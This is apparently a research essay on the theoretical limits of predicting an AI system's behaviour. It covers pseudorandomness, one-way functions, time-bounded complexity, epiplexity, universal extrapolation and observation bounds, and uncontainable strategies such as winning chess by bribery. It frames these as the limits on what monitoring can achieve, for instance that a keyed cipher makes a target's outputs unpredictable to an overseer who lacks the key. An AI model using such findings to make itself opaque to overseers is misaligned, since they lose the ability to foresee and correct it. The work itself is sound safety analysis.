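The cipher in this example works as a pseudorandom generator. Budinich and Fortnow (2011), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, give the standard definition. A generator G turns a random seed of ℓ bits into a longer string of n bits in polynomial time. It is pseudorandom if, for every fast test C that answers 0 or 1 and every constant c, the difference

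|Pr[C(output of G) = 1] − Pr[C(n coin tosses) = 1]|

is below 1/nᶜ for all large enough n. A test might count the ones, look for repeated blocks or try to compress the string. The definition concerns a family of generators with ever longer seeds. For one cipher with a 256-bit key, we have to name figures instead, such as a difference of at most 2⁻⁴⁰ for every test of up to 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali required that no fast program, given the bits a pseudorandom generator has produced so far, could guess the next one with a probability noticeably above one half. In 1982 Andrew Yao proved that this is equivalent to requiring that no fast program could tell the generator's output from random bits noticeably better than chance.

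One direction is easy. If a program correctly predicts bit i of the generator's output 60% of the time, we can use it as a test by checking whether its guess is right, because it would be right only 50% of the time on coin tosses.

For the other direction, suppose a test returns 1 on 60% of the generator's million-bit outputs but on 50% of coin-toss strings. Consider mixed strings whose first i bits come from the generator and the rest from coin tosses. As i goes from zero to a million, the probability that the test returns 1 rises from 50% to 60%, so for some i the step from i − 1 to i raises it by at least a ten-millionth. A predictor for bit i takes the bits before it, picks a value for bit i at random, fills the remaining places with coin tosses and runs the test. If the test returns 1, the predictor keeps the value it picked, and otherwise it switches to the opposite one. Its prediction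 is right with probability one half plus the rise at i, or at least 0.5000001.

That edge is tiny, but the definition rules out even edges this small once n is large. So if an overseer cannot predict better than a coin toss at any position, it also has no fast statistical test that can detect anything unusual about the target's output.

### One-way functions

A one-way function f is quick to compute, but given f(x) for a random n-bit x, any polynomial-time program's chance of finding an input that produces f(x) shrinks faster than 1/nᶜ for every c. Multiplying two large primes is a well-known candidate, because nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product. A large quantum computer could recover them quickly, but cryptographers have other candidates that quantum computers are not known to break.

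Any generator that stretches its seed enough is a one-way function. If someone could recover seeds from outputs, they could test whether a string came from the generator by trying to recover a seed and running the generator on it. This would reproduce a genuine output but almost never a string of coin tosses, since hardly any strings have a seed. Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby proved the much harder converse in 1999, that any one-way function can be used to build a pseudorandom generator.

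### Recognising that a short program exists

If the cipher is secure, an overseer without the key cannot find out in a reasonable time even whether the output has a short, fast program. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a Kᵗ of about a million bits, while the cipher's output has a Kᵗ of at most 5,300 bits, so a fast method of computing Kᵗ would tell them apart and the cipher would not be secure.

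Liu and Pass (2020) proved in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* that one-way functions exist if and only if Kᵗ is mildly hard to compute on average. "Mildly hard" means that, for some polynomial p(n), every polynomial-time program, including those that use randomness, gets Kᵗ wrong for at least 1/p(n) of all n-bit strings once n is large enough. The time limit t can be any polynomial in n that is at least (1 + δ)n for some constant δ > 0.

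Approximating a string's time-limited description length can only be mildly hard, because most strings are incompressible. For million-bit strings, a program that always outputs "a million" is within about 20 bits of the correct length for all but one string in a million. Liu and Pass show that any fast program that does slightly better than this trivial one could be used to break every one-way function.

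The proof that the hardness of Kᵗ gives a one-way function uses a function whose input is a number ℓ and a string of bits. The function runs the first ℓ bits as a program for t steps and outputs ℓ together with the result. Someone who could invert it could compute Kᵗ(z) by using the inverter to search for a program of each length ℓ that outputs z, and taking the smallest ℓ that works. The inverter only has to succeed on typical outputs of the function, which are not evenly distributed over all strings. But every n-bit string z has a program not much longer than itself, so z appears at least about 1/n times as often as it would among uniformly random strings. An inverter that rarely fails on the function's outputs therefore rarely fails on random strings.

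In the other direction, a program that computes Kᵗ correctly for most strings might still be wrong about every output of the generator, because those outputs are so rare. Liu and Pass avoid this problem with a generator that lengthens its seed by only a few bits and preserves nearly all of the seed's randomness. Its outputs are common enough that a program with few errors must be right about many of them.

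Their proof also shows that computing the length of the shortest fast program is hard on average if and only if finding the program is hard on average. The worst case is less clear. *Hardness Along the Boundary* (Liu and Pass, 2025) shows that one-way functions exist if a restricted version of the problem is hard in the worst case, but only under strong assumptions about removing randomness from algorithms.

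No one has proved that Kᵗ is hard to compute, even in the worst case. Anyone who receives a short program can check it by running it for t steps, so such a proof would show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve. A proof that Kt is hard to compute would not have such dramatic consequences, but *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) lists the question as a long-standing open problem.

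Russell Impagliazzo and Levin proved that if one-way functions did not exist, a fast method could extrapolate the output of any polynomial-time program that tosses coins. Given the first part of the output, the method could sample a continuation with roughly the right probabilities without seeing the tosses. An overseer without the key could use it to recover the predictable part of any such cipher's output.

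### How far the gap can go

Nandakumar, Pulari and colleagues (2024), in *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension*, compare two measures of infinite sequences: Kᵗ per bit under polynomial time limits, and how well a polynomial-time gambler could do by betting on each bit in turn. Any sequence that such a gambler can exploit also has low Kᵗ per bit. If one-way functions exist, the converse fails, because some sequences need almost no description per bit, yet no polynomial-time gambler can do much better on them than on coin tosses. Without time limits, the two measures always agree.

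The infinite setting also removes the objection that a predictor could have the key built in. The sources of the sequences keep drawing new random bits as seeds, though far fewer than they output, so no finite program could contain all the seeds.

Despite these results, a search can still find some short programs. Silva built a system that looks for short programs that generate number sequences and the outputs of cellular automata. It accepts a program only if the program is shorter than the data and correctly predicts terms left out of the search. It succeeded on 2,383 of 3,914 sequences, including rule 30. Predicting rule 30's output seems to require step-by-step simulation, but the rule is short enough for a search to find.

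Search time can also depend heavily on the search method. Silva describes programs that contain a hidden k-bit number. A candidate program with any wrong bit matches none of the target's output, so a search that uses only how well each candidate matches needs about 2ᵏ⁻¹ attempts on average, or about 550 billion for 40 bits. A method that uses the first output term can compute the number with a few arithmetic operations per bit. But if one-way functions exist, then for some families of targets with short, fast programs, every polynomial-time method fails to find the program for almost every target.

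### How many secret bits a target needs

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ, so the player who wants a match is trying to predict the other's choice. The only safe strategy is to toss a fair coin in every round, which takes a million random bits for a million rounds.

Suppose the other player computes every choice from a seed of only 256 random bits. Budinich and Fortnow show that a predictor with unlimited time wins nearly every round. It lists all 2²⁵⁶ possible seeds and their choices, discards the seeds that do not fit the game so far, and predicts the choice that most of the remaining seeds produce. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining seeds, so the predictor is wrong at most 256 times.

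*When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) extends this to every repeated game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If both players have unlimited time and optimal play in a single round requires β random bits, n rounds require βn bits. If both must run in polynomial time and one-way functions exist, they can instead use a pseudorandom generator with a seed whose length can grow as slowly as any fixed root of n.

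If one-way functions do not exist, the players again need random bits in proportion to the number of rounds. Hubáček and colleagues prove this with a predictor that tries to learn the opponent's random bits from past moves. The predictor plays a safe strategy until a learning algorithm can predict the opponent's next move with high confidence, and then plays the best reply. Their proof guarantees a gain in only one round, so the average advantage may be as small as a constant divided by the number of rounds. It is still an open question how much more a fast predictor could win.

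A target with more time than the overseer may need even fewer secret bits. Budinich and Fortnow show that if the opponent has a fixed polynomial time limit and the player may exceed it, a seed of length proportional to log n is enough under plausible assumptions. The opponent has time to list all the seeds of that length, but not to compute the moves each one produces.

In some games, players can benefit from being predictable. Hubáček and colleagues give an example in which both players earn 3 points a round by cooperating. The players can cooperate openly until the final round, because each would punish the other for deviating. They toss a coin only in the final round, so each needs just one random bit, however long the game lasts.

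### Five targets compared

The table below gives rough values for five targets that each output a million bits. The overseer has a 20,000-bit program and 2³⁰ steps, and "the code" includes all inputs, such as coin tosses and keys. For these targets, Kᵗ given the code shows whether an overseer with access to the code can predict the output. No row shows this for an overseer without access, because the digits of π and the cipher's output have similar values in every row.

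| | Constant output | Coin tosses | Digits of π | Long search | Keyed cipher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program length, K | Under 100 bits | About 1,000,000 bits | A few thousand bits at most | 1,000 bits | At most 5,300 bits |
| Running time from the code | 2²⁰ steps | 2²⁰ steps | Under 2³⁰ steps with a fast method | 2⁴⁰ steps | Under 2³⁰ steps |
| Logical depth | Shallow | Shallow | Shallow except at low significance | More than 2³⁰ steps | Shallow except at low significance |
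| Kᵗ at 2³⁰ steps | Under 100 bits | About 1,000,000 bits | Several thousand bits at most | About 1,000,000 bits | At most 5,300 bits |
| Kᵗ at 2³⁰ steps, given the code | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero | About 999,000 bits | Near zero |
| Levin complexity, Kt | Under 120 | About 1,000,020 | Several thousand at most | 1,040 | At most 5,330 |
| Computational depth at 2³⁰ steps | Near zero | Near zero | A few thousand bits at most | About 999,000 bits | About 5,000 bits at most |
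| Can an overseer with the code predict it? | Yes | Yes, by reading the tosses | Yes | No, at most 58% right | Yes, by using the key |
| Can an overseer without the code predict it? | Yes | No, 50% right | Yes, once it recognises π | No, at most 58% right | No, about 50% right if the cipher is secure |

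## Time-bounded entropy and learnable behaviour

None of the measures in the table separates the digits of π from the cipher's output, because each measure applies to a single string and both strings have short, fast programs. An overseer who cannot predict the cipher lacks only the key. A measure that reflects this has to account for what the target would have output with a different key. Time-bounded entropy does so because it applies to a *source*, a process that produces each possible string with some probability.

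### Surprise and structure

If a model gives a string x the probability P(x), the *surprise* of x is log₂ 1/P(x) bits. A string with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprise of 10 bits, and a code based on the model needs about 10 bits to record it. Claude Shannon defined the entropy of a source as the average surprise under its true probabilities, which is the lowest average any model can achieve, however long it runs.

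Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, add a time limit. Their models are programs that can calculate the probability of any n-bit string, and can also draw random strings with those probabilities, in at most T(n) steps. For a source X, let P* be the model within this limit that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the model's length in bits and E is the average over the source's outputs. If several models tie, P* is the shortest. The two terms then give two measures:

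S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

H_T(X) is the time-bounded entropy, the surprise that remains under the best model. S_T(X) is the *epiplexity*, short for "epistemic complexity", which measures the structure that an observer with this much time can learn from the source.

For a million coin tosses, the best model gives every string the same probability, so the time-bounded entropy is a million bits. The epiplexity is only the few bits it takes to write that model. A source that outputs either 0101… or 1010…, each with probability one half, has almost no time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

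A longer model is better only if it reduces surprise by more bits than it adds in length. Suppose a 1,000-bit rule about chess openings reduces surprise by one bit per game. The best model includes the rule once the data contain more than 1,000 games, so epiplexity usually grows with the amount of data. Giving the observer more time can increase either epiplexity or time-bounded entropy, but never their sum.

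### Pseudorandom sources

Theorem 9 of Finzi and colleagues concerns a pseudorandom generator that stretches k secret bits into n bits. Let a be the largest advantage that any polynomial-time test has in telling the output from coin tosses. For observers limited to polynomial time, the theorem gives

n − 2 − na < H_T ≤ n + c and S_T ≤ c + na,

where c is a constant. To such an observer, the output is almost entirely random and has almost no structure to learn.

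The proof uses a test for each fast model P and whole number j from 1 to n. The test accepts a string if P saves at least j bits on it, meaning that P gives it a probability of at least 2^−(n−j). Probabilities add up to one, so at most 2^(n−j) strings can pass, and a string of coin tosses passes with probability at most 2^−j. The test is fast because P is, so the generator's output passes with probability at most 2^−j + a. Adding these bounds over all j shows that P saves at most about 1 + na bits on average. Since a model that gives every string the same probability needs only n + c bits in total, the best model cannot be much longer than this one.

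For the cipher with a random 256-bit key, n is a million. If no relevant test has an advantage of more than 2⁻⁴⁰, the time-bounded entropy is more than 999,997 bits. The source's Shannon entropy is 256 bits, because a model with unlimited time could try every key. Every string the source produces has a Kᵗ of at most 5,300 bits.

This value limits prediction accuracy. We can turn a predictor that is wrong on a fraction ε of the bits into a model by giving each of its predictions a probability of 1 − ε. The model's average surprise is then nH(ε), where H(ε) is the function from the earlier error bounds. Since this must be at least about n − 2, ε must be at least 0.499. A fast overseer can therefore correctly predict at most about 50.1% of the cipher's bits, averaged over all keys.

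The earlier bound from Kᵗ also included the length of the overseer's program, because someone could have written the answers into the program. The length isn't needed here, because the source's key is chosen after we fix the overseer.

If we also fix the key, so that the source always prints the output for that key, the time-bounded entropy falls to zero and the epiplexity is at most about 5,300 bits, because a model can contain the key. The string and the time limit are the same as before, but the source no longer includes the other keys. An overseer that uses time-bounded entropy must therefore express what it does not know about the target as a probability distribution. The choice of distribution is obvious for a cipher with a random key, but for a single trained AI system the source might include the randomness of its training, its inputs or its own random choices, and each version can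 give a different value.

### Information from computation

A program that takes no input cannot produce output with a Kolmogorov complexity much higher than its own. This limit does not hold for time-bounded entropy. Finzi and colleagues prove that a deterministic pseudorandom generator, which expands a k-bit seed into n bits, raises time-bounded entropy by almost n − k bits. They give AlphaZero as an example of useful structure created by computation, since its short program produces weights containing megabytes of information.

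The order in which an observer sees data also matters. An observer that sees two large primes first can predict their product, but if it sees the product first, no known method lets it predict the primes quickly on an ordinary computer. Shannon entropy gives the same total for both orders. Finzi and colleagues prove that if f is a one-way function that permutes the n-bit strings, the time-bounded totals for seeing its input first and seeing its output first differ by more than any fixed multiple of log n.

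Mathematicians can prove very little about how much learnable structure a source contains. Theorem 10 shows that if one-way functions exist, some sources have an epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the output in bits. The proof uses a family of functions, one for each secret key, that no fast observer can tell from random functions. Each source has its own fixed key and produces random inputs paired with that function's results. Any one model fits only a tiny fraction of the keys, and there are too few very short models to cover every key, so some source needs a longer one. For a million-bit output, log₂ n is only about 20. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is far below the amount of structure that natural data seem to contain.

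### Estimates from training runs

Nobody can search through all programs for the best model, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks instead. A network's *loss* is its average prediction error, measured in bits, on data it has not yet trained on. With random data the loss never falls, and with very simple data it falls quickly and then levels off. With richly structured data it keeps falling for a long time. The area between the loss curve and the final loss estimates how many bits of structure the network has learned. The final loss multiplied by the amount of data estimates the time-bounded entropy.

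The time limit covers both training and use. Training a network with N parameters on D tokens (the small pieces the data are split into) takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and running it on M tokens of test data takes about 2NM. Finzi and colleagues vary network size and training length to find the shortest total description within a given time limit.

The area under the curve is only a rough estimate because it is the difference between two upper bounds. A second method trains a student network on samples drawn from a teacher network. The more closely the two networks agree, the fewer bits it takes to record which samples the student received, and the full record is a true description of the student. This method is typically two to ten times slower than the first. The first method's estimates are usually several times higher, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

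In one experiment, networks saw a random row of 64 black and white cells and had to predict the row after 48 steps of a cellular automaton. For rule 15, which produces a repeating pattern, the networks quickly learned to predict perfectly, so time-bounded entropy and epiplexity were both low. For rule 54, the loss fell slowly throughout training, which indicates high epiplexity. For rule 30, the networks made no progress. Finzi and colleagues conclude that rule 30 produces the maximum time-bounded entropy and no epiplexity.

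The conclusion about rule 30 is too strong. Computing 48 steps on 64 cells takes 3,072 cell updates, far less work than training a network. A short program that applies the rule predicts every row perfectly, so under the formal definition the entropy is close to zero at any time limit that allows this program. In a separate experiment with eight steps, a network learned to predict rule 30 forwards. A high estimate can therefore mean that a good model exists but the training method failed to find it.

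Rule 54 shows how an observer with less time may need a longer model. Finzi and colleagues compared networks that predict the final row directly with networks that first write out the rows in between. With small compute budgets, the direct networks did better and their epiplexity rose as compute increased, probably because they were learning how moving patterns behave and collide. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better and the epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had learned the short rule, which takes more time to apply.

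The same method found the most epiplexity in web text, less in chess games and the least in small images. Epiplexity was a tiny part of the total information in all three datasets. In the images, more than 99% of the information was random detail, such as the exact colours of individual pixels.

### Universal extrapolation

A low time-bounded entropy does not guarantee that an overseer can predict the target, because the definition leaves out the work of finding the best model. The cipher with one fixed key has a time-bounded entropy of zero, but an overseer without the key cannot predict it. To find out when prediction succeeds, we need results about methods that learn from past behaviour.

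The most ambitious such method would be *universal extrapolation*, which predicts any fast program's further output from its output so far. Impagliazzo and Levin's *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances* (1990) states that it is "possible precisely when cryptography is not".

Solomonoff's theory can be adapted to a time limit by running a universal machine on random bits for T steps. Let M_T(x) be the probability that the output begins with x. To predict the next bit after x, an overseer compares M_T(x0) with M_T(x1), where x0 and x1 are x followed by 0 and by 1.

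Drawing random outputs from the machine is easy, but estimating M_T(x) for a given x is harder because the overseer has to work backwards from x to the random inputs that could have produced it. If one-way functions do not exist, a fast method can do this for typical outputs. If they do exist, every fast method fails on the outputs of pseudorandom generators. Impagliazzo and Levin add that this dichotomy holds separately for each input length, so the same technology might allow extrapolation at some lengths and support cryptography at others.

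The 1990 paper omitted the proof of its main proposition on extrapolation. Hirahara and Nanashima published the first written proof in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (2023) and worked out how many observations the method needs.

Suppose the target is a program of d bits that may toss coins. The universal machine's random input begins with this program with a probability of about 2⁻ᵈ, so the machine produces any given output with at least about 2⁻ᵈ times the target's probability of producing it. An overseer using M_T therefore has at most about d bits more surprise over the whole sequence than one that knows the target's true probabilities, or an average of d/m bits per observation over m observations. Ignoring constant factors, about d/(ε²δ) observations are enough for forecasts to be within ε of the true probabilities at all but a fraction δ of positions. For a 1,000-bit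 target, with ε and δ both equal to 0.1, this is a million observations.

The 2023 result covers typical targets, meaning programs that some efficient random process is likely to produce. For other targets, the running time can grow exponentially with the computational depth of the target's program. A fast process rarely produces a deep program, by the slow growth law, but a program that took a long time to create may be deep relative to a short time limit. An overseer applying this guarantee to a trained AI system would need a time limit that covers both the training and the system's later behaviour.

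### Predicting every fast program

*Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025) removes the restriction to typical targets. It assumes that a fast randomised method can approximate time-bounded description length. Given any string x of n bits and any time limit t, the method must return a number at least K(x) and at most a multiple of log n above Kᵗ(x). Under this assumption, a single algorithm with running time polynomial in t predicts the output of every s-bit program that runs for t steps.

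The proof divides the history into blocks and measures how many bits are needed to describe each block given all the earlier ones. With unlimited time, these lengths add up to about the length of a description of the whole history, but with a time limit the total can be much larger. For example, the cipher's output has a 5,300-bit description, but a fast observer without the key needs about 128 bits to describe each of its 7,813 blocks, even given all the earlier ones. The assumption rules out such cases, so the total for the blocks exceeds the length for the whole by at most a multiple of log t per block. Most blocks then have low computational depth given the earlier blocks, and the algorithm can quickly sample likely continuations.

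The assumption is almost certainly false, because a fast method that approximates Kᵗ this well would break every cipher of the kind described above. The theorem still shows what stops a fast overseer from predicting a fast target without its code. If the overseer could recognise which strings have short, fast programs, it could also predict them.

Even under the assumption, this overseer is not weaker than the target in the usual sense, because a running time that is polynomial in t can be much longer than t. If the overseer has less time than the target, the time hierarchy theorem still applies, whether or not cryptography is possible. The polynomial bound also does not distinguish between running times of n² and n¹⁰. Finzi and colleagues likewise separate only polynomial time from everything else in their proofs, but they suggest that much smaller differences, such as between quadratic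 and cubic time, may matter for neural networks.

The guarantee also allows failures at a fraction δ of positions, which are not identified. If δ is 1%, 10,000 forecasts in a million may be completely wrong, possibly including those that matter most for safety. Reducing δ sharply increases the number of observations needed. For the polynomial-time algorithm, this number is proportional to s/(ε⁶δ⁵), ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the size of each item. When ε and δ are both 0.1, this is 100 billion times s. A second version needs only about s/(ε²δ) observations, or 1,000 times s, but it must be given the total number of observations in advance, and its running time is t raised to a power proportional to 1/δ. If that power were exactly 1/δ, predicting a target that runs for a million steps would take 10⁶⁰ steps with δ at 0.1.

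Goldberg and colleagues note that general results like these cover very broad classes of sources, and that more restricted learning problems are more likely to have fast solutions. An overseer that already knows much about how its target works may therefore face an easier problem.

### How much behaviour an overseer must watch

Having more time does not remove the need for observations. Hirahara and Nanashima prove that any method able to predict every s-bit program must sometimes see a number of observations at least proportional to

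s/ε² + s/δ,

even if the method has unlimited time.

The example for the second term is a program that contains a secret string of s/2 bits, outputs it one bit at a time and then outputs zeros forever. For any method the overseer uses, a diagonal argument gives a secret string on which its forecast is off by at least one half for every bit of the string. If the overseer may fail on only a fraction δ of m observations, then s/2 can be at most δm, so m must be at least s/(2δ). For a program of a million bits and a failure rate of 1%, that is at least 50 million observations.

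The first term reflects how much data it takes to estimate probabilities. Telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time takes on the order of a hundred tosses, and halving the difference roughly quadruples that number.

Program length therefore determines how much behaviour an overseer must watch in the worst case, and the overseer also needs enough computing time to turn those observations into predictions. Extra observations do not always make up for a lack of time, or the reverse. For the cipher, an overseer with unlimited time needs only a few hundred bits of output, while one with little time gains almost nothing from watching a billion. The secret-string program takes almost no computation to predict, but extra time does not help because the overseer has to see each secret bit before it knows it.

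An overseer that has the target's code can read these bits instead of inferring them from the target's behaviour. For an overseer without the code, the bound gives a rough idea of how many observations a general guarantee would require for a large AI system. If the system's program has a trillion bits, a method that works for every program of that length might need 50 trillion observations to reduce its failure rate to 1%.

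This is a worst-case bound, so a particular target may need far fewer observations. Legg's Theorem 4.3 is also a worst-case result, but it concerns the length of the predictor instead of the number of observations. That predictor has to be long because it must eventually stop making mistakes however slow the target is. Hirahara and Nanashima's predictor is given the target's time limit, so its program can be short and it can get the information it needs from the history.

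### Prediction and compression

Hirahara and Nanashima also prove, without any unproved assumption, that the next bit of a source with N-bit outputs can be predicted efficiently if and only if the outputs can be compressed efficiently block by block.

We compress a source by cutting its output into blocks of a fixed length and describing each block with a short program. Each program may use all the earlier blocks and must run in polynomial time. The exact definition averages over random programs, which gives nearly the same lengths. Compression succeeds if, for every constant ε > 0, some block length keeps the average total program length below the source's Shannon entropy plus εN. Prediction succeeds if, for every constant ε > 0, a fast method gives forecasts within ε of the true probabilities at all but a fraction ε of positions.

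A good predictor gives a good code because likely outcomes can have short descriptions. If the predictor gives the next bit a 99% probability of being 1, for example, recording a 1 takes only about 0.015 bits. Conversely, a good code can be used for prediction. The predictor runs random programs on the earlier blocks, keeps those whose output matches the part of the current block seen so far, and uses the next bit of their output as its forecast.

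Coin tosses pass both tests, because their descriptions are as short as their entropy allows and the correct forecast is always 50%. A family of secure ciphers whose keys grow with N fails both. The output's Shannon entropy is only the length of the key, but blocks of any fixed length take almost as many bits to describe as they contain. To predict the output, the overseer therefore needs short, fast descriptions of each new block, given what it has already seen, as well as a short description of the whole output.

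The proof provides a single sequence of algorithms that can predict any source that some efficient method can predict, so an overseer would not need to know which method suits its target. In practice, these algorithms are much too slow. If a program for the digits of π takes 3,000 bits, random bits will produce it about once in 2³⁰⁰⁰ attempts. The theorem treats this number as a constant because it does not grow with N.

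For the same reason, the theorem does not distinguish π from one particular cipher with a 256-bit key. Trying all 2²⁵⁶ keys also takes constant time. The cipher becomes hard in the theorem's sense only when the keys keep growing. An actual overseer can predict π but not the cipher, because mathematicians have already found a program for π and nobody has found the key.

The equivalence holds for single bits or blocks of constant length, and for accuracy that stays fixed as N grows. Whether it extends to longer blocks is still an open problem.

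### Learning labels for unpredictable items

An overseer may not need to predict the target's next output if it can see the output and only has to judge it, for example as harmful or harmless. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner in this position. In each round, an unknown process produces an item, and the learner predicts its label and then sees the correct one. The labels follow a fixed rule, unaffected by the learner.

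They assume that the rule belongs to a known class with a limited *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of items that rules in the class can label in every possible way. For example, each rule in the class of thresholds gives a number the label 1 if it is at least some fixed value and 0 otherwise. This class has a VC dimension of 1, because a threshold can give a single number either label but can never label the smaller of two numbers 1 and the larger 0.

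A learner needs only a modest number of examples for such a class when the items are independent, but learning can fail, even for thresholds, when each item can depend on the earlier ones in any way. Voitovych and colleagues prove that learning succeeds if the process generating the items runs in polynomial time, even if the learner does not know the process and the process is impossible to predict.

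The algorithm runs random programs to generate sample items. It then lists candidate rules that cover every way the class can label those samples, and predicts by giving more weight to candidates that have made fewer mistakes. This only requires drawing random outputs, which is easy, whereas universal extrapolation requires drawing outputs that continue a given history, which is infeasible if one-way functions exist.

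Let K be the time-bounded description length of the process and d the VC dimension. Over R rounds, ignoring constant factors, the efficient algorithm makes at most

d log R + d·2^(K + 2 log K)

mistakes. Another algorithm makes at most about d log R + dK, but its running time is exponential in R. Suppose d is 1 and a process based on the cipher has a K of 5,300 bits. In a million rounds, the slow algorithm would make at most about 5,320 mistakes, or roughly 0.5%. The bound for the efficient algorithm is more than 2⁵³⁰⁰, so it says nothing about any number of rounds that could actually take place.

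If secure ciphers exist, no better analysis could bring the efficient bound close to the slow one. Suppose the rule is a threshold between 0 and 1 whose binary digits are the cipher's output. The process always presents the midpoint of the range in which the threshold must still lie, starting with 1/2. Each label reveals one more digit of the threshold, so predicting the label is as hard as predicting the cipher's next bit. A fast learner without the key will therefore be wrong about half the time for as long as the cipher remains secure. The process can choose these midpoints only because it contains the key, which is information about the rule the learner is trying to learn.

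## Predicting outcomes without predicting actions

### Vingean uncertainty

A club player facing a champion chess engine cannot predict its next move but can be almost certain of losing. LessWrong calls this *Vingean uncertainty*. The more capable we think a system is, the less sure we are of its exact actions and the more confident we are of their outcome.

A chess player's confidence that an engine will win can come entirely from past results. Under the Elo system, which rates players by their results, someone rated 800 points below an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10²), or about 1%. Suppose the player can narrow each of the engine's moves down to four equally likely candidates. The player's uncertainty about the moves is then 2 bits each, or 80 bits over a 40-move game. If we ignore draws and give the engine a 99% chance of winning, the uncertainty about the result is 0.08 bits.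 If X is the sequence of actions and f(X) is the outcome, the entropy of X can be large while the entropy of f(X) is close to zero.

We cannot learn how uncertain the outcome is from any measure of the whole sequence. For example, in a game of 20 turns, the player goes left or right on each turn. The designer chose the correct move for each turn by tossing a coin, and a player wins only by making all 20 correct moves. An expert has seen the designer's list of correct moves, and a novice guesses. The overseer knows this but has not seen the list.

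To the overseer, all 2²⁰ move sequences are equally likely from either player, so both sources have an entropy of 20 bits. Yet the expert always wins, and the novice wins about once in a million games. In a game of a million turns, these measures would still not distinguish the players. Either player's moves would almost certainly have low logical depth, and a program length and time-bounded description length of about a million bits. The time-bounded entropy would also be about a million bits for both.

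These measures do not capture the connection between the moves and the list. The overseer knows that the expert's moves match the list without knowing what is on it. In chess, the rules take the place of the list, since they determine which moves are good, but the overseer does not have time to work out which ones those are. This is why an overseer can give the same odds for the next move of Deep Blue and of RandomBlue, which draws its moves at random from those odds, and still expect opposite results. The overseer should take an unlikely move from Deep Blue as a sign that it has found something better than the overseer had noticed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

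### Side effects and unimagined strategies

Yampolskiy, whose proof concerns exact actions, quotes two writers who think useful predictions about superintelligence are possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects a superintelligence to colonise space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and competing agents to follow some patterns of economic rationality. He adds that a superintelligence's creators could influence its values, so the world would probably settle into whatever state those values favour most. Michael Nielsen argues that we can at least exclude some possibilities, such as those that violate the laws of physics.

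We may not even need to know the goal to predict the outcome. In an example from LessWrong, people who found superconducting cables in an alien machine could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently, whatever the electricity was for.

Bostrom's argument seems less reassuring than Nielsen's, because it requires the creators to know which values the system actually has. Even an overseer who knows the goal may not know how the system will pursue it. Yampolskiy replies that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world, and that most of them have bad side effects. Whether the target reaches its goal and whether it harms anybody are different functions of the same sequence of actions, so an overseer can be certain about the first without knowing the second.

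Whether a target does harm also depends on how it chooses among plans, not only on how many of them are harmless. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 plans for reaching a goal are harmless, but the fastest one is not. A target that picks a plan at random will rarely do harm, but one that always picks the fastest will do harm every time.

The overseer may also fail to think of the plan at all. Yudkowsky calls a system cognitively uncontainable if we cannot hold all of its possible strategies in our minds. Even a system less capable than us may be uncontainable if it searches a part of the strategy space that people handle badly. The LessWrong entry *strong uncontainability* describes a more extreme case. Someone from the 10th century who wanted to cool a house might think of diverting a stream through the living room, but not of an air conditioner. Even with the exact blueprint, they would not expect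 it to work, because they would not know how pressure relates to temperature. This is the reverse of Vingean uncertainty, since the observer knows every step but cannot foresee the result.

Narrow domains such as noughts and crosses limit such surprises. But a real game takes place in a room with people and electronics in it. The Alignment Forum entry *real is rich* lists ways to win at chess that include drugging the opponent, switching the pieces and bribing the referees. An overseer who predicted only that the system would win would be right in each case.

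When we understand the physics well, we can rule out some outcomes whatever strategy an agent uses. *strong uncontainability* gives an example from chemistry, where we can be confident that no agent can turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemical reactions. We have no comparable guarantee about human psychology, because people keep discovering surprising ways to influence one another. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether the outcomes an overseer fears lie in a domain whose limits we know.

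### Coarse-graining

Physicists often predict large-scale outcomes without following the details, such as the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules. *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (Israeli and Goldenfeld, 2004) tests whether this is possible for cellular automata, including some that Wolfram believed to be computationally irreducible.

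They grouped the cells into blocks of N and replaced each block with one coarse cell, using a fixed rule P that discards some detail. The coarse description is valid if running the automaton for N steps and then applying P always gives the same result as applying P first and then running a second, coarse automaton for one step. An overseer who cares only about the coarse cells can then run the coarse automaton instead of the original.

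Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld used blocks of three cells and made a coarse cell black only if all three cells in the block were black. The coarse automaton is then rule 128, in which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black one step earlier. Suppose a row contains a run of 300 black cells, forming 100 complete blocks, with white cells on either side. The run loses one coarse cell from each end at every coarse step, which is three ordinary steps. After 90 ordinary steps, or 30 coarse steps, 40 coarse cells are left, which we can calculate without simulating anything.

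On a random row, the coarse forecast soon becomes uninformative. A coarse cell is black after t coarse steps only if 2t + 1 neighbouring coarse cells were all black at the start, and each has a one in eight chance of starting black. After three coarse steps, the probability that a given coarse cell is black is (1/8)⁷, or less than one in two million. The overseer can safely predict that almost every block will contain some white, but has learned nothing else about their contents.

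Israeli and Goldenfeld tried all 256 elementary rules, the simplest automata, and found valid coarse descriptions for 240. The 16 failures included rule 30. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (2020), Song and Grochow later searched every possible coarse-graining from one elementary rule to another with blocks of up to seven cells. They found 56 new ones but none for those 16 rules, though nobody has proved that none exists for them.

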